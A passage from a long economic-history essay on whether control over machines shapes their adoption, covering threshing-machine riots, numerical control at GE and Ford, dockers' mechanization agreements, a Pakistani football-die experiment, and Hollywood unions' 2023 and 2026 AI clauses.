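The splits support only a broad version of the control argument, because the threshing machine belonged to the farmer or his landlord almost everywhere. Labourers differed in whether they had anything of their own, or another employer to go to, when the machine arrived. Griffin reports that after the riots, labourers who were used to harvesting with sickles broke scythes. This counts against a narrower version of the argument based on ownership, because a labourer could own a scythe. They probably objected to the work it saved.

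### Who saved and who paid

Who decided to use the machine did matter in another way, because English parishes had to support their own poor. They did this through a local property tax, and farmers paid much of it.

Suppose a farmer pays £20 each winter for hand threshing, and a machine would do the job for £12. The displaced men then need £10 in parish relief, of which he pays a tenth. He saves £8 and pays £1 more in tax, so he is £7 better off. The other taxpayers pay the remaining £9, so taxpayers as a whole, including the farmer, are £2 worse off, and the men have lost half their income. The farmer would buy the machine, but a parish meeting that counted all the costs would refuse it, even if nobody there cared about the labourers.

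In an 1816 open letter to the Luddites, William Cobbett defended machinery, arguing that employers would spend the wages they saved on other work. But after the riots he wrote that threshing machines were not profitable, and that farmers as well as labourers would gain if men threshed by hand instead of doing "useless work with half a belly-full".

The example works only if the machine saves less than the relief costs. If the machine did the job for £5, even the parish meeting would want it. The labourers would then need a share of the saving. The meeting could afford to give them one but would have no selfish reason to do so.

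### Sentences and concessions

The authorities were slow to act. Magistrates were responsible for keeping order and relied on volunteers, many of whom were reluctant to help at first. Many farmers agreed to a minimum wage. Some put their machines away to placate the labourers, others on their landlords' orders. Sympathy probably explains part of this, and the parish tax gave farmers without machines a reason to side with the labourers, but farmers who feared for their barns would also have made these concessions.

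A new government took office in November 1830 and was much tougher on the rioters. The authorities had arrested more than 2,000 people by December. The courts passed 252 death sentences, though the government commuted most of them, and many prisoners went to Australia as convicts. The riots may have helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote, but not to farm labourers.

### Did the riots keep the machines away?

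Hobsbawm thought the labourers of 1830 were the most effective machine-breakers, because threshing machines never returned on the old scale. If he was right, people who owned no machines and could not vote held back a technology for years, which would be strong evidence that control of a machine can matter more than its efficiency.

In *Rage Against the Machines*, a 2017 working paper revised in October 2019, Voth and Caprettini tested whether the riots slowed the adoption and invention of machines. They counted advertisements for threshing and mowing machines in eight years between 1832 and 1853, and recorded where inventors lived when they registered patents. A parish at the average distance from a machine-breaking riot, 32 kilometres, was home to a third more inventors than a parish where one had happened. Among parishes within 35 kilometres of an attack on a threshing machine, one at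 the average distance adopted 42 percent more machines than one where an attack had happened. According to the abstract, adoption and patenting slowed "for decades".

This result is missing from the December 2019 draft and from the article published in September 2020, whose abstract ends by discussing enclosure instead. There is no explanation for the omission in either version. The journal publishes short articles, so the result may have been cut for lack of space, but readers who cite the working paper for it are relying on a finding that is not in the published version.

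The evidence was also weaker than the percentages suggest. Before adjusting for other differences between parishes, both estimates fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Farmers who had seen a neighbour's ricks burn might also have kept their threshing machines but left them out of their advertisements.

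## Numerically controlled machine tools after 1945

The croppers and the farm labourers could break the machines, bargain over them or look for other work, but they had no influence on the design, which inventors had already finished. Testing the claim that owners' interests influence which machines get built requires a case in which buyers could choose between two designs for the same job and left some record of their reasons. American metalworking after the Second World War comes close to such a case.

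A machine tool cuts metal to shape. In the 1940s a machinist running a lathe or a milling machine read the drawing, decided the order and speed of the cuts, and guided the tool by hand. Special-purpose machines could already mass-produce a single part, but many shops worked in small batches. Engineers wanted a machine that could switch from one part to another by changing a tape of instructions.

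### Recording a machinist or writing a program

With record-playback, a machinist makes the first part by hand while the machine records its movements on magnetic tape. When somebody plays the tape back, motors repeat the movements and cut a copy. With numerical control, a programmer in an office calculates the tool's path from the drawing and puts the instructions on tape as numbers, so nobody has to make the part by hand first.

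*Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), a history first published in 1984, compares record-playback to a player piano that reproduces a pianist's performance, and numerical control to the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from cards punched from a drawing. Machinists could make recordings with the skills they already had, but writing a numerical program took mathematics and, for complicated parts, a computer. Noble argues that managers and the US Air Force preferred numerical control partly because it moved decisions from the shop floor to the office.

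Record-playback could also have hurt most machinists. Its developers promoted it as a way to multiply the skill of a few outstanding men and hire cheaper operators for the rest of the work. Kurt Vonnegut, then a publicist at General Electric, based his novel *Player Piano* on the company's system and on the workers it might make unnecessary. Employers were choosing between two labour-saving machines, and record-playback would have left them dependent on a small number of skilled men.

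### Why General Electric dropped record-playback

Two General Electric engineers, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, demonstrated their record-playback system in Schenectady, New York, in 1947. It repeated a machinist's movements to within a thousandth of an inch. The company had lost a long strike the year before, and its managers were trying to regain control of the shops.

General Electric sold one full record-playback system, which it soon converted to a form of numerical control. Orrin Livingston, a consulting engineer on the project, later told the historian David Noble that managers liked numerical control because they could write down what they wanted and hand it to someone, with no need to "get your hands dirty, or argue". Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications, said that numerical control put the machine in managers' hands, and asked why they shouldn't have it.

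These men were recalling events from decades earlier, and they and their colleagues also gave other reasons. The system had about two hundred electronic tubes, and visitors thought it too complicated for a workshop. The engineers had trouble stopping and restarting a recording. The motors introduced small errors during both recording and playback. General Electric also dealt only with machine-tool builders, who had little wish to make their own designs obsolete.

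Noble thinks more time and money could have fixed much of this. Numerical control also had serious faults. The first machines in aircraft factories stood idle about 80 percent of the time in 1959, because they broke down or had no tapes to run. But numerical control had a customer willing to pay for repairs, training and further development.

### The Air Force and the technical case

The U.S. Air Force paid for the research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where engineers demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952. It then ordered 105 machines for its contractors' factories when only three systems existed, and paid the contractors to learn to use them. One estimate put total public spending at more than $62 million.

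The Air Force had a technical reason to want numerical control. ASME's *VAULT // 1958* explains that supersonic aircraft and missiles needed the greatest strength for the least weight, so manufacturers wanted to mill whole sections from single pieces of metal instead of riveting smaller ones together. In 1951 the aircraft maker Lockheed asked for a mill that could control five directions of movement and work faster than any operator could. Recording a machinist's movements would not have met this requirement, because a machinist could not make those cuts at that speed.

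Noble accepts this limit but says that more than 90 percent of metalworking lay within a machinist's abilities. That figure is a good reason to doubt that numerical control suited the whole industry, but it doesn't show that the Air Force was wrong to buy it to make wings.

The technical case for numerical control had gaps even for wings. The company that won the Lockheed order planned to use record-playback, tracing a metal pattern slowly and replaying the tape faster, but it changed to numerical programs before the 1955 demonstration. Thomas Edwards, the first Air Force official to oversee the MIT project, had long experience of metalworking and thought recorded motion would be much cheaper for machine tools. A colleague recalled that Edwards's superiors had already spent too much on the numerical approach to try another.

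The MIT engineers also wanted to find uses for digital computers. Money already spent and enthusiasm for a new technology are therefore part of the explanation, and neither required anyone to think about unions.

Some of the advertised advantages did not depend on numerical control. Modern Machine Shop reported in 1956 that a tape made at a planning desk could be copied by telephone anywhere in the world. This appealed to the Air Force, which wanted to be able to move production between factories in an emergency. But Lloyd Sponaugle, who applied for a patent on a record-playback system in 1944, had pointed out that a recording could also control distant machines.

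### Ford turns down a cheaper method

The best evidence for Noble's argument comes from a cost comparison at Ford's tool and die shop in Dearborn, Michigan. In the late 1960s Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor who had come up from the shop floor, spent a few hours teaching two machinists to write programs for straight cuts, using a desk calculator and five or six commands. He had the machinists and Ford's programming office prepare tapes for the same three parts. The machinists' programs cost a fifth as much as the office's and took a quarter of the time.

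Ford used Kuhn's method for about eighteen months. As contract talks approached, the union insisted that its members keep the programming work, and Ford ordered Kuhn to return to the office method. "What does it matter who controls the programming if it's cheaper?" Kuhn asked later. In 1972 he tried a version of record-playback, tracing a model of a car part to produce the tape, but Ford dropped that as well.

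The saving mattered because Ford often made a tape to cut a single die. Suppose an office program costs $500, a machinist's program costs $100 and cutting each part costs $50. For one part, the machinist's program reduces the total cost from $550 to $150. Over a thousand parts, it reduces the cost of each only from $50.50 to $50.10.

In this case, after the union tried to keep the work, a buyer passed over a cheaper method that seems to have worked as well. That is close to what the claim about design predicts, but the account is Kuhn's own, and he tested only three parts.

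Ford may also have been protecting its profits. If the union had won the right for its members to do the programming, it could have bargained over programmers' pay and numbers for years, and perhaps in other plants. An owner can turn down a cheap method because he expects that giving up control would cost him more later.

### Braverman, Marglin and Landes

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which Noble draws on, gave the best-known account of deskilling. Braverman argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution so that they can hire lower-paid workers to carry it out.

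Splitting a job between skilled and unskilled workers saves money even if no one works faster. Suppose a job takes eight hours, only two of which need a machinist, and a machinist earns $6 an hour and an unskilled worker $3. A machinist who does the whole job costs $48. Splitting it costs $12 for the skilled hours and $18 for the rest, or $30 in total. The owner saves more than a third, and the machinist loses three-quarters of his work.

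Braverman used numerical control as an example of deskilling, but he thought machinists could easily learn to write the programs. In his view, the machine made it convenient to separate programming from machining, and employers chose to do so.

In *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974), Stephen Marglin applied the argument to earlier workshops that had no new machinery. In Adam Smith's account of a pin workshop, each man repeats one step. Marglin objected that one man could do every step himself in large batches and still save most of the time lost in changing tasks. He concluded that employers divided the work to make themselves necessary, since a man who only sharpens points has no pins to sell. Factories then let employers discipline workers more strictly, as in the early power-loom mills.

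The historian David Landes rejected this argument as an essentially ideological misreading of history. If employers added nothing, he asked, why didn't workers hire the machines and expertise themselves and keep the profit? In his view, merchants had long wanted to supervise workers directly, but factories spread only when powered machinery made them profitable.

Landes's question is a good one for pin-making, which needs little equipment. It is easier to answer for milling machines, because few machinists could have afforded one or got a bank loan to buy one. Ford's machinists could evidently do the programming more cheaply, but they could not profit from that unless Ford allowed it.

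Landes's argument about cost is stronger, since an owner may adopt a machine that lets him hire cheaper labour whether or not he cares about control. The Ford case is useful because the cheaper method left workers more control.

Noble made a broader argument in Multinational Monitor (1984), citing a study of metalworking which found that direct labour made up about 10 percent of production costs, while 80 percent of engineering effort went into reducing it. He suggested that control explained the mismatch. It might, but a machinist's pace also determines how much an expensive machine produces, so managers could reasonably care about his pace as well as his wage.

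### Workers without foremen at Lynn

In the early 1960s, General Electric paid operators of numerically controlled lathes at its aircraft-engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, less than men on conventional lathes, on the theory that the operators' decisions were now programmed on the tape. The union won the higher rate for the same machines in 1965, after a 28-day strike.

Numerically controlled machines still depended on their operators, who had to adjust the cutting speed to produce good parts because castings varied and tools wore down. When supervisors treated them as button-pushers, some operators stopped making the adjustments. By 1968 the lathe section had the plant's highest scrap rate and lowest productivity, and a study team of managers concluded that the company had designed the jobs badly.

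General Electric began its Pilot Program that autumn with seven lathes and 21 operators. The operators had no foreman, chose their own lunch breaks and earned a 10 percent bonus. From June 1970 they also scheduled their own work, did the paperwork and could reject faulty parts from other sections. Noble reports that output and machine use rose immediately and manufacturing losses fell. Austin De Groat, the program's manager, calculated a net saving of $190,000. In 1971 the company extended the program to about sixty people.

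A year later General Electric's negotiators told the union that labour costs, machine use and quality had not improved. The union could not disprove this because the company had never supplied figures from before the trial. The company measured machine use by the share of working time during which a tape was running, so operators could look slow when managers had scheduled the work badly. A visiting General Motors executive thought costs had fallen but noted that nobody could prove it, since there was no starting measure and the products had changed.

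In 1971 a corporate manager raised concerns about the implications of "delegating management responsibilities to hourly employees, especially in a unionized plant". Foremen returned in 1974, and the company ended the program in 1975. Noble says that machine use, output and quality then dropped sharply.

Noble concludes that General Electric cared more about power than about production or profit, but the evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The same corporate manager asked whether the company was paying too much, and union branches at other plants were taking an interest in the bonus. One manager put the program's cost at $800,000 a year. General Electric may have ended a productive arrangement to keep control, or an expensive one to protect its pay scales, and its poor records make it hard to tell which. The operators showed they could run the lathes without a foreman, but the company could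 withdraw their authority at any time.

### Who programmed the machines elsewhere

Kuttner and the journalist James Fallows both objected to the book's picture of deskilling in letters to the *New York Review of Books*. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, wrote that aerospace firms had fewer than 10 percent of the numerically controlled machines in use. He said the typical user was a small job shop, which makes parts to order, and that numerical control raised workers' skills there. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired its history but doubted that automation almost always takes skill away.

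Kuttner was an employer, so he may have seen the change more favourably than his workers did. But his account is compatible with much of Noble's history, since the Air Force could have pushed the first machines towards office programming while small shops later adapted simpler ones to their own needs.

In a 1968 British survey, Erik Christenson, a consultant to the Trades Union Congress, found that machinists kept control of automatic machines only where they could program them by record-playback or other manual methods. In those cases they also kept their old rates of pay. But he found only six record-playback machines, and he expected most firms to move control to planning departments.

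Cheap electronics later made the machine's design less decisive for where people programmed it. Computer numerical control, or CNC, put a small computer at the machine, so an operator could write or correct a program there. *New Technology and Craftsmen's Skills in Great Britain and West Germany* (Sorge, Hartmann and colleagues, 1982) compared how firms in the two countries used CNC. German firms more often gave programming to skilled shop-floor workers, while British firms tended to keep it in a separate department. Sorge and colleagues expected the use of microelectronics to reflect each country's existing way of working rather than change it, and they criticised theories of capitalism that neglect such national differences.

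This is good evidence that employers can use the same machine on different terms. It gives less support to the view that ownership is decisive, because private firms owned the machines in both countries. Training probably explains part of the difference, since German employers had access to many workers who had served an apprenticeship. The comparison also weakens the claim about design, at least for later machines, because employers could choose who programmed CNC machines.

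### Designing AI to extend skill

Acemoglu and Johnson, with the economist David Autor, now make a similar argument about AI. *Building pro-worker AI* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable". AI could do this by making people better at their current work, helping them learn, or enabling them to take on new tasks.

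A hypothetical boiler repair company could buy one of two systems. One diagnoses each fault and tells an untrained fitter which part to replace. The other shows an experienced technician similar past faults and lets her decide. Both might repair the same number of boilers, but the company would need the technician only with the second.

In a longer paper, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economists argue that firms may invest too little in tools like the technician's because developers and employers have the wrong incentives, past choices make some paths easier to follow than others, and people in business share a "pro-automation ideology". All of this resembles the history of numerical control, in which each year of spending on one method made the other look less realistic.

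The paper also considers nine policy directions, including intellectual property protection for workers' expertise. Machinists might have viewed record-playback differently with such protection, because each would have had a claim on every part cut from his tape.

The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, says he does not know what the term means after reading the paper. His complaint is fair because a technology can make one group's skill more valuable and another's less. Numerical control, for example, raised the demand for programmers and let employers manage with fewer machinists. A tool that lets a novice do an expert's work may raise the novice's pay and lower the expert's, so a government that wants to help workers has to decide which workers to help.

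AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that millions of business decisions, not a plan made in Washington, determine what a technology does to jobs. Numerical control is a partial counterexample, since the Air Force paid for the research, placed the first large order and influenced the industry's standards. But it is weak support for government steering of technology, because the machines the Air Force wanted were too complicated and expensive for most small shops.

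Evidence on what firms now buy is limited. MIT Sloan reported in 2026 that much corporate adoption of AI aims at automation, meaning that firms want to do existing tasks faster, more cheaply or with fewer people. It described this pattern in general terms without counting purchases, and doing tasks faster could include using a tool that helps a skilled person.

AI purchases may also be a poor guide to how companies use the technology. A company can use the same general-purpose AI model to replace its technicians or to advise them, so buying the model determines less about how it will be used than buying an office-programmed milling machine did in 1955. In that respect AI looks more like the CNC machines that British and German firms used in different ways.

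## Union contracts over machines: the docks in 1960 and Hollywood since 2023

Ford's machinists could write programs and General Electric's lathe operators could run their section without a foreman, but both companies took the work back when it suited them. A union contract makes that harder if the union bargains before the machine makes its members easy to replace. In 1960 West Coast dockers let employers use machinery with almost no restrictions in return for money and security. Since 2023 Hollywood's writers and actors have tried to keep a say over generative AI, software that produces text, images and voices.

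### What the dockers sold

In the 1950s most cargo still crossed the docks in sacks, crates and bundles. The dockers' union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had won strict rules about how gangs moved it. The rules limited the weight of a sling load (the cargo a winch lifts at one time) and set the number of men in a gang. They also required dockers to put some cargo down on the dock and pick it up again, even if it had arrived ready to load.

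Harry Bridges, the union's leader, and his colleagues decided that they could not fight machinery this way for ever. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the ILWU had few allies in the labour movement, the government harassed it, and its members wanted pensions and health benefits. In October 1960, after two years of talks, the union signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the employers' Pacific Maritime Association.

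The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change working methods and bring in labour-saving devices. It ended the double handling and set the basic gang on a ship at eight men and a boss, with two or four more when the men moved cargo by hand. No rule could require an employer to hire "unnecessary men".

A less conspicuous clause probably mattered as much. If the union disputed how many men a new method needed, the employer could use his own number while the dispute went through the grievance procedure. Dockers could still stop work over a genuine danger and complain about "speed-up". But the agreement defined speed-up as too heavy a load on the individual worker, so they could not object merely because a machine let fewer men move more cargo.

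### Who paid and who qualified

The employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years. With $1.5 million already in hand, the fund came to $29 million. Part of it guaranteed registered men a minimum weekly income if the new methods cut their hours, but not if a fall in trade did. The rest paid for benefits that the union chose, including early retirement. If dockers stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, roughly one day's share of the annual payment.

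The employers' contribution was fixed, so if the fund could not cover all the promised benefits, the dockers' guarantees would be cut in proportion. The workers therefore carried the risk that machines would displace more men than either side expected. But trade grew during the 1960s, helped by the Vietnam War, and employers never had to pay the weekly guarantee.

Only men who were fully registered when the agreement was made could claim from the fund. An encyclopedia article, *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*, describes the ranks on the waterfront. Fully registered "A" men belonged to the union and had first call on work. Partly registered "B" men got jobs when the A list ran out, and had only the welfare and holiday benefits of the ordinary contract. Casual workers were hired last. In 1963 the union and the employers removed 82 B men from the San Francisco register, and the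 men spent years fighting the decision in court.

FoundSF estimates that the agreement saved shippers and the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. The employers' payments into the fund came to about 15 percent of that, though the dockers' share of the gains was larger because they also won wage increases. Even so, the employers seem to have paid little for the work rules.

### Then came the containers

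The agreement deals with pallets, packaged lumber and larger sling loads but never mentions containers. A container is a steel box packed at a factory or warehouse and lifted by crane between lorry and ship. Containers let a smaller gang do the old job, and they also moved much of it inland, to people who were not dockers.

This changed what the ILWU wanted. In the 1971 talks it asked for more control over container work and better guarantees. It rejected the employers' offer mainly because the offer provided too little job security, and its members began a long strike that July.

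The loss of work was most visible in New York. According to Marc Levinson's history of the container, *The Box* (2006), employers in Manhattan hired dockers for about 1.4 million days of work in 1963–64 and about 127,000 in 1975–76. Part of that decline came from work moving across the harbour to New Jersey, which had room to stack containers. But the work of carrying goods piece by piece disappeared on both coasts, under different unions and contracts, which is strong evidence that the container itself caused the loss. The contracts affected how much of the loss fell on the men already working on the docks.

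The dockers who remained on the West Coast did well. Lincoln Fairley, the ILWU's former research director, wrote in a 1979 book, quoted at length in Air Freight News, that the dockers' setback had been "only temporary" and that they had accepted the machines partly because the work became easier. He had taken part in the negotiations, so he was judging his own work, but later figures support him for the registered men. *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions*, in the Los Angeles Business Journal, describes a contract under which employers paid $42,000 a year for the health benefits of each of 10,500 members. The annual pension after 35 years would rise from $39,900 to $63,000.

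In that contract, as in 1960, employers paid for the right to modernise. In 2019, during a dispute over a permit for Pier 400 in Los Angeles, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) wrote to the port that its more recent agreements with the ILWU had also allowed automation.

### The East Coast says no to full automation

Dockers on the East and Gulf Coasts belong to another union, the International Longshoremen's Association. In October 2024, 45,000 of them struck for three days. They went back to work after employers agreed to raise top pay by 62 percent over six years, from $39 an hour to $63, on condition that the two sides reached a deal on automation by 15 January, as Fortune (2025) reported.

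The longshore union and the employers settled a week early. Employers got more freedom to bring in new technology but have to hire new workers when they do. They still cannot use equipment "devoid of human interaction", according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. They also need the union's agreement on staffing before they introduce semi-automated machines. Nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the contract, which runs until September 2030.

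The dockers won this partly because of where they work. A port strike holds up everyone else's goods within days, and employers cannot unload container ships away from a port. It also helped that Joe Biden kept his promise not to intervene under a 1947 law that presidents of both parties had used in port disputes. If he had ordered the dockers back to work, the union might have won less, even though the technology would have been the same.

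The raise from $39 to $63 an hour also means an employer saves much more by replacing a docker, just as the handloom weavers' high pay made the power loom worth building. Without the limits on machines, the raise would have increased the members' risk of losing their jobs.

### Paying football makers to accept a cutting die

The 1960 fund covered every fully registered docker on the coast. The B men and casual workers outside it also had lower priority for work, so comparing the two groups would not show whether the money changed anyone's behaviour. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes a fair comparison of this kind that economists made, on a much smaller scale, in Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes a large share of the world's hand-stitched footballs.

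A standard football has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons. Workers cut them from sheets of artificial leather by pressing a metal cutter, called a die, through the sheet. Hexagons fit together neatly, but pentagons leave gaps. The economists designed a die that nested the pentagons more closely, so that a sheet yielded about 270 of them instead of 250. In May 2012 they gave it to 35 firms chosen at random. Another 18 firms got cash instead, and 79 got nothing.

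The 35 firms received the die for free, and it saved material from the first sheet. Yet after fifteen months only five of them were using it in production, along with one firm that had not received it.

The economists suspected that the way firms paid their cutters was the problem. Most cutters earned a piece rate, so they gained nothing when the owner bought less leather, and the new die slowed them down while they learned to use it. For example, a cutter who makes 500 rupees a day and works a fifth more slowly for the first few weeks would lose 100 rupees a day, while the owner would keep all the savings on leather. Cutters also know more about cutting than owners, so an owner is likely to believe a cutter who says the die is no good.

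In the autumn of 2013 the economists went back to the 31 firms that had received the die and were still making balls. They reminded 15 of the firms how the die worked. At the other 16, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's earnings each if they showed the owner that they could use the die. Printers had to match their designs to its new layout. The offer came to less than $300 per firm.

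| Firms not yet using the die | No payment | Offered payment |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 13 | 13 |
| Accepted the offer | – | 8 |
| Went on to adopt the die | 0 | 5 |

If the payment had made no difference and five of these 26 firms would have adopted anyway, the chance of all five being in the paid group would be about 2 percent. The sample is small, but the result is unlikely to be luck.

It is less clear why the payment worked. It may have made up for the cutters' lost earnings, or the demonstration may have convinced owners who had heard only bad reports. Both explanations depend on the cutters having withheld useful information. It also seems odd that owners who stood to save money every month did not offer a bonus themselves. The economists think that some owners did not realise their workers were misleading them, and that changing an established pay system has its own costs.

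These cutters had no union and no legal right to refuse the die, but they had enough control over it to keep it out of use. A small payment was enough to get their cooperation because the die threatened a few weeks' pay and not their jobs. They could get that payment only once, because after the demonstration the owner knew what the die could do.

### Hollywood's clauses of 2023

Writers and actors bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents the studios and streaming services. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118. AI was among the main disputes in both strikes. Reynolds (2023) notes in *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* that the directors' union settled its AI terms three months before the writers did.

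The writers' clauses concern credit, consent and disclosure. Showbiz411's *A.I. Banned* reprints the guild's summary, though its headline is exaggerated because studios may still use AI. Credit matters because a writer's fee and residuals, the payments for later showings, depend on it. Without a rule, a studio could generate a bad first draft with a chatbot and pay a writer the lower rewrite rate to fix it. Under the contract, AI output does not count as literary or source material, so the human still counts as the first writer.

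Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require them to. The company must also tell writers if any material it gives them was generated by AI. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts, and the guild reserved the right to argue that they could not.

The actors' clauses centre on the digital replica, a computer-made copy of a particular performer's voice or likeness. A producer who makes one while employing an actor needs consent to use it, and generally pays for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. If the replica is made another way, such as from old footage, the producer still needs consent, but the 2023 contract left the fee to individual bargaining.

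A synthetic performer resembles no identifiable person, so there is no one whose consent a producer could seek. The 2023 contract required producers who wanted to use one to notify the union and bargain with it.

The Hollywood contracts let writers refuse to use a chatbot on a job, but they did not require studios to make as many films or hire as many people as before.

### What changed in 2026

Both unions reached new agreements in spring 2026 without a strike. In April, WGA (2026) announced that the writers had approved theirs by 4,282 votes to 456. In June, more than 90 percent of voting actors approved theirs, with a turnout of about 19 percent, according to *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton 2026).

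The writers kept the 2023 protections and gained a clause about training. A company that licenses their scripts to train a commercial AI system must now notify the guild and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any", but the clause does not guarantee payment. Under the full text published by WGA (2026), the duty applies only when an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and the AI system is open to the public. So a studio that trains its own private model on its own library does not have to notify the guild under this clause.

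Health insurance seems to have been more urgent than AI for the writers in 2026, and they used most of their limited bargaining power on it. In its summary, the guild projects at least $321 million in extra contributions to a health fund that fewer jobs and rising medical costs had strained.

The actors won more detailed terms. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists them:

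- A replica that a producer makes from film footage, with no body scan, now gets the same protection as one made from a scan.
- An actor whose replica came from outside the production must get at least the daily minimum rate, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them.
- From July 2027 producers need consent before they use a replica to dub an actor into another language.
- During a strike, producers may not use a replica for work that needs the actor's consent and that the actor could refuse to do.

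The strike rule protects the others. A strike works because filming stops without actors, but a studio with a stock of replicas might keep filming. Machines can shift bargaining power by themselves, and here the union used a contract to prevent that. The rule does not mention synthetic performers.

Many people expected the union to demand that producers who cast synthetics, or AI-generated performers, pay into a fund whatever a human would have earned for the role. People called this the "Tilly Tax", after the synthetic actress Tilly Norwood. Studio sources told TheWrap that the studios would not consider it because their use of synthetics was still hypothetical (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*). Producers instead agreed not to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They must bargain first, and if they break the terms, the union can seek damages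 greater than a human actor's pay.

The contract does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that the uncertainty will deter producers, who would also have to allow about a month for bargaining and arbitration. He may be right about studios with tight schedules and good alternatives. But an arbitrator could just as easily weaken the rule for everyone by reading the phrase broadly.

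Producers must also show that a synthetic performer is better than a replica of a real actor. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that the two can do nearly the same things. If so, the contract pushes studios towards the replica, for which they must get the actor's consent and pay the actor. That would support the claim that control influences which machines firms choose, but no studio has yet had to make this choice in public.

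### Disputes over the clauses

Arbitrators seem not to have published any ruling on the film and television clauses so far. The informative disputes come from nearby industries.

In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA complained to the US labour board about Fortnite, a video game in which Darth Vader spoke with an AI voice modelled on the late James Earl Jones. Jones had reportedly signed over the rights to his voice. According to the law firm Proskauer, the union objected that the game company had introduced the AI voice without notifying the union or bargaining with it. SAG-AFTRA pointed out that other actors used to earn money by imitating Vader in games. Jones's ownership of his voice did not protect those actors, and only a collective say over its use could have.

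The journalists' union at POLITICO won a clearer victory. An arbitrator found that the company broke its contract by launching two AI products, including live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention, without the agreed safeguards. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) gives the union's account. The ruling shows that workers can enforce a contract clause about AI, but it came in late 2025, more than a year after the convention, and the tools may already have changed by then.

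### Selling control or keeping a say

| Agreement | What the workers secured | Who decides about the next machine |
|---|---|---|
| West Coast docks, 1960 | $29 million for guarantees and benefits | The employer, subject to a grievance |
| East Coast docks, 2025 | New hires alongside new machines | The employer within limits, with union agreement on staffing |
| Writers, 2026 | Human credit, disclosure, no compulsory AI | The studio, except over the writer's own use |
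| Actors, 2026 | Consent and pay for replicas | The actor for most replicas; bargaining or an arbitrator for synthetics |

In 1960 the West Coast dockers gave up control over new machines in return for a share of the gains. They got the money whether or not the machines succeeded, but the amount reflected what both sides expected at the time. The dockers had negotiated with pallets and forklifts in mind, and within fifteen years they were working with containers.

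Workers who keep a say can bargain again when the technology changes, but this can discourage investment. Suppose a machine costs an employer $500,000 and will save $700,000 over its life. If the workers agree in advance to accept $100,000, the employer still gains $100,000 and buys the machine. If they can wait until the employer has bought it and then demand half the saving for letting it run, the employer keeps only $350,000 of the saving and loses $150,000 overall. An employer who foresees this doesn't buy the machine, and the workers get nothing.

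Economists call this the hold-up problem. It explains why employers will pay well for a union to give up its control over machines outright, and it is also a reason to bargain before the employer buys them. The East Coast contract and the synthetics clause both require employers to talk to the union first. The problem is smaller for AI than for cranes, because a studio can rent a model by the month and has much less money to lose if bargaining fails.

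A union also trades away some of its bargaining power for a limited time when it agrees to a contract's length. The studios proposed four years instead of the usual three, and SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says that the union accepted only after employers made the extra year worthwhile. The writers' and actors' terms are now mostly fixed until 2030. Until then, the writers can ask for talks about AI twice a year, but they have little to threaten the studios with if the talks go badly.

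Consent is also weaker than a sale because each actor decides alone, and an unknown actor who refuses a scan may fear losing the part to somebody who agrees. Producers now need a business reason for asking, though they don't have to volunteer it. A minimum rate protects that actor better than a right to refuse, because no actor can undercut the others by accepting less.

### Do these bargains only protect insiders?

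Critics of the croppers say that organised workers defend their own position at the expense of customers and newcomers, and the same objection can be made to these contracts. It applies easily to the 1960 agreement, which covered the "present" registered men "minus attrition", so the guaranteed group would shrink as men retired or died. Young people who might have become dockers a decade later got no compensation, and B men helped produce the savings without sharing in the fund. The restrictions that East Coast dockers keep also hurt importers and their customers, to the extent that they make the ports slower or more expensive.

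Hollywood has a similar problem. A writer currently needs to earn $46,759 a year from covered work to qualify for the guild's health plan, and the minimum will rise to $53,773 in July 2027, according to the guild's summary. Writers who get less work because of AI or a shrinking industry may lose their health coverage.

The unions reply that their contracts can cover newcomers as well as current members. An actor in her first film gets the daily minimum for a replica, and a first-time writer cannot be required to use a chatbot. The International Longshoremen's Association (2025) says that its contract "protects current ILA jobs" and will also create more of them as new technology arrives. The employers' promise to hire people for particular machines supports this claim to some extent, but they did not promise that total employment would grow.

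Another reply is that if the ILWU had refused to sign in 1960, the money would have gone elsewhere, and there is no reason to think employers would have paid it to the casual workers. This is a good defence of the fund but not of its eligibility rules, because the union could have divided the fixed sum of $29 million differently. The agreement let the ILWU decide the size of the benefits, but the two sides had jointly limited them to fully registered men.

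## Industrial robots in the United States and Germany

Industrial robots allow a cleaner comparison than the cases of the dockers and the actors, who worked with different machines, under different laws and in different decades. Factories in the United States and Germany installed much the same robots in the same years, but German workers have legal rights over workplace decisions that most American workers lack. If the control argument is right, the robots should have done German workers less harm.

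An industrial robot runs without an operator, and engineers can reprogram it for several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing. Cranes and looms are not industrial robots, because each has only one use. The car industry owns more of these robots than any other industry.

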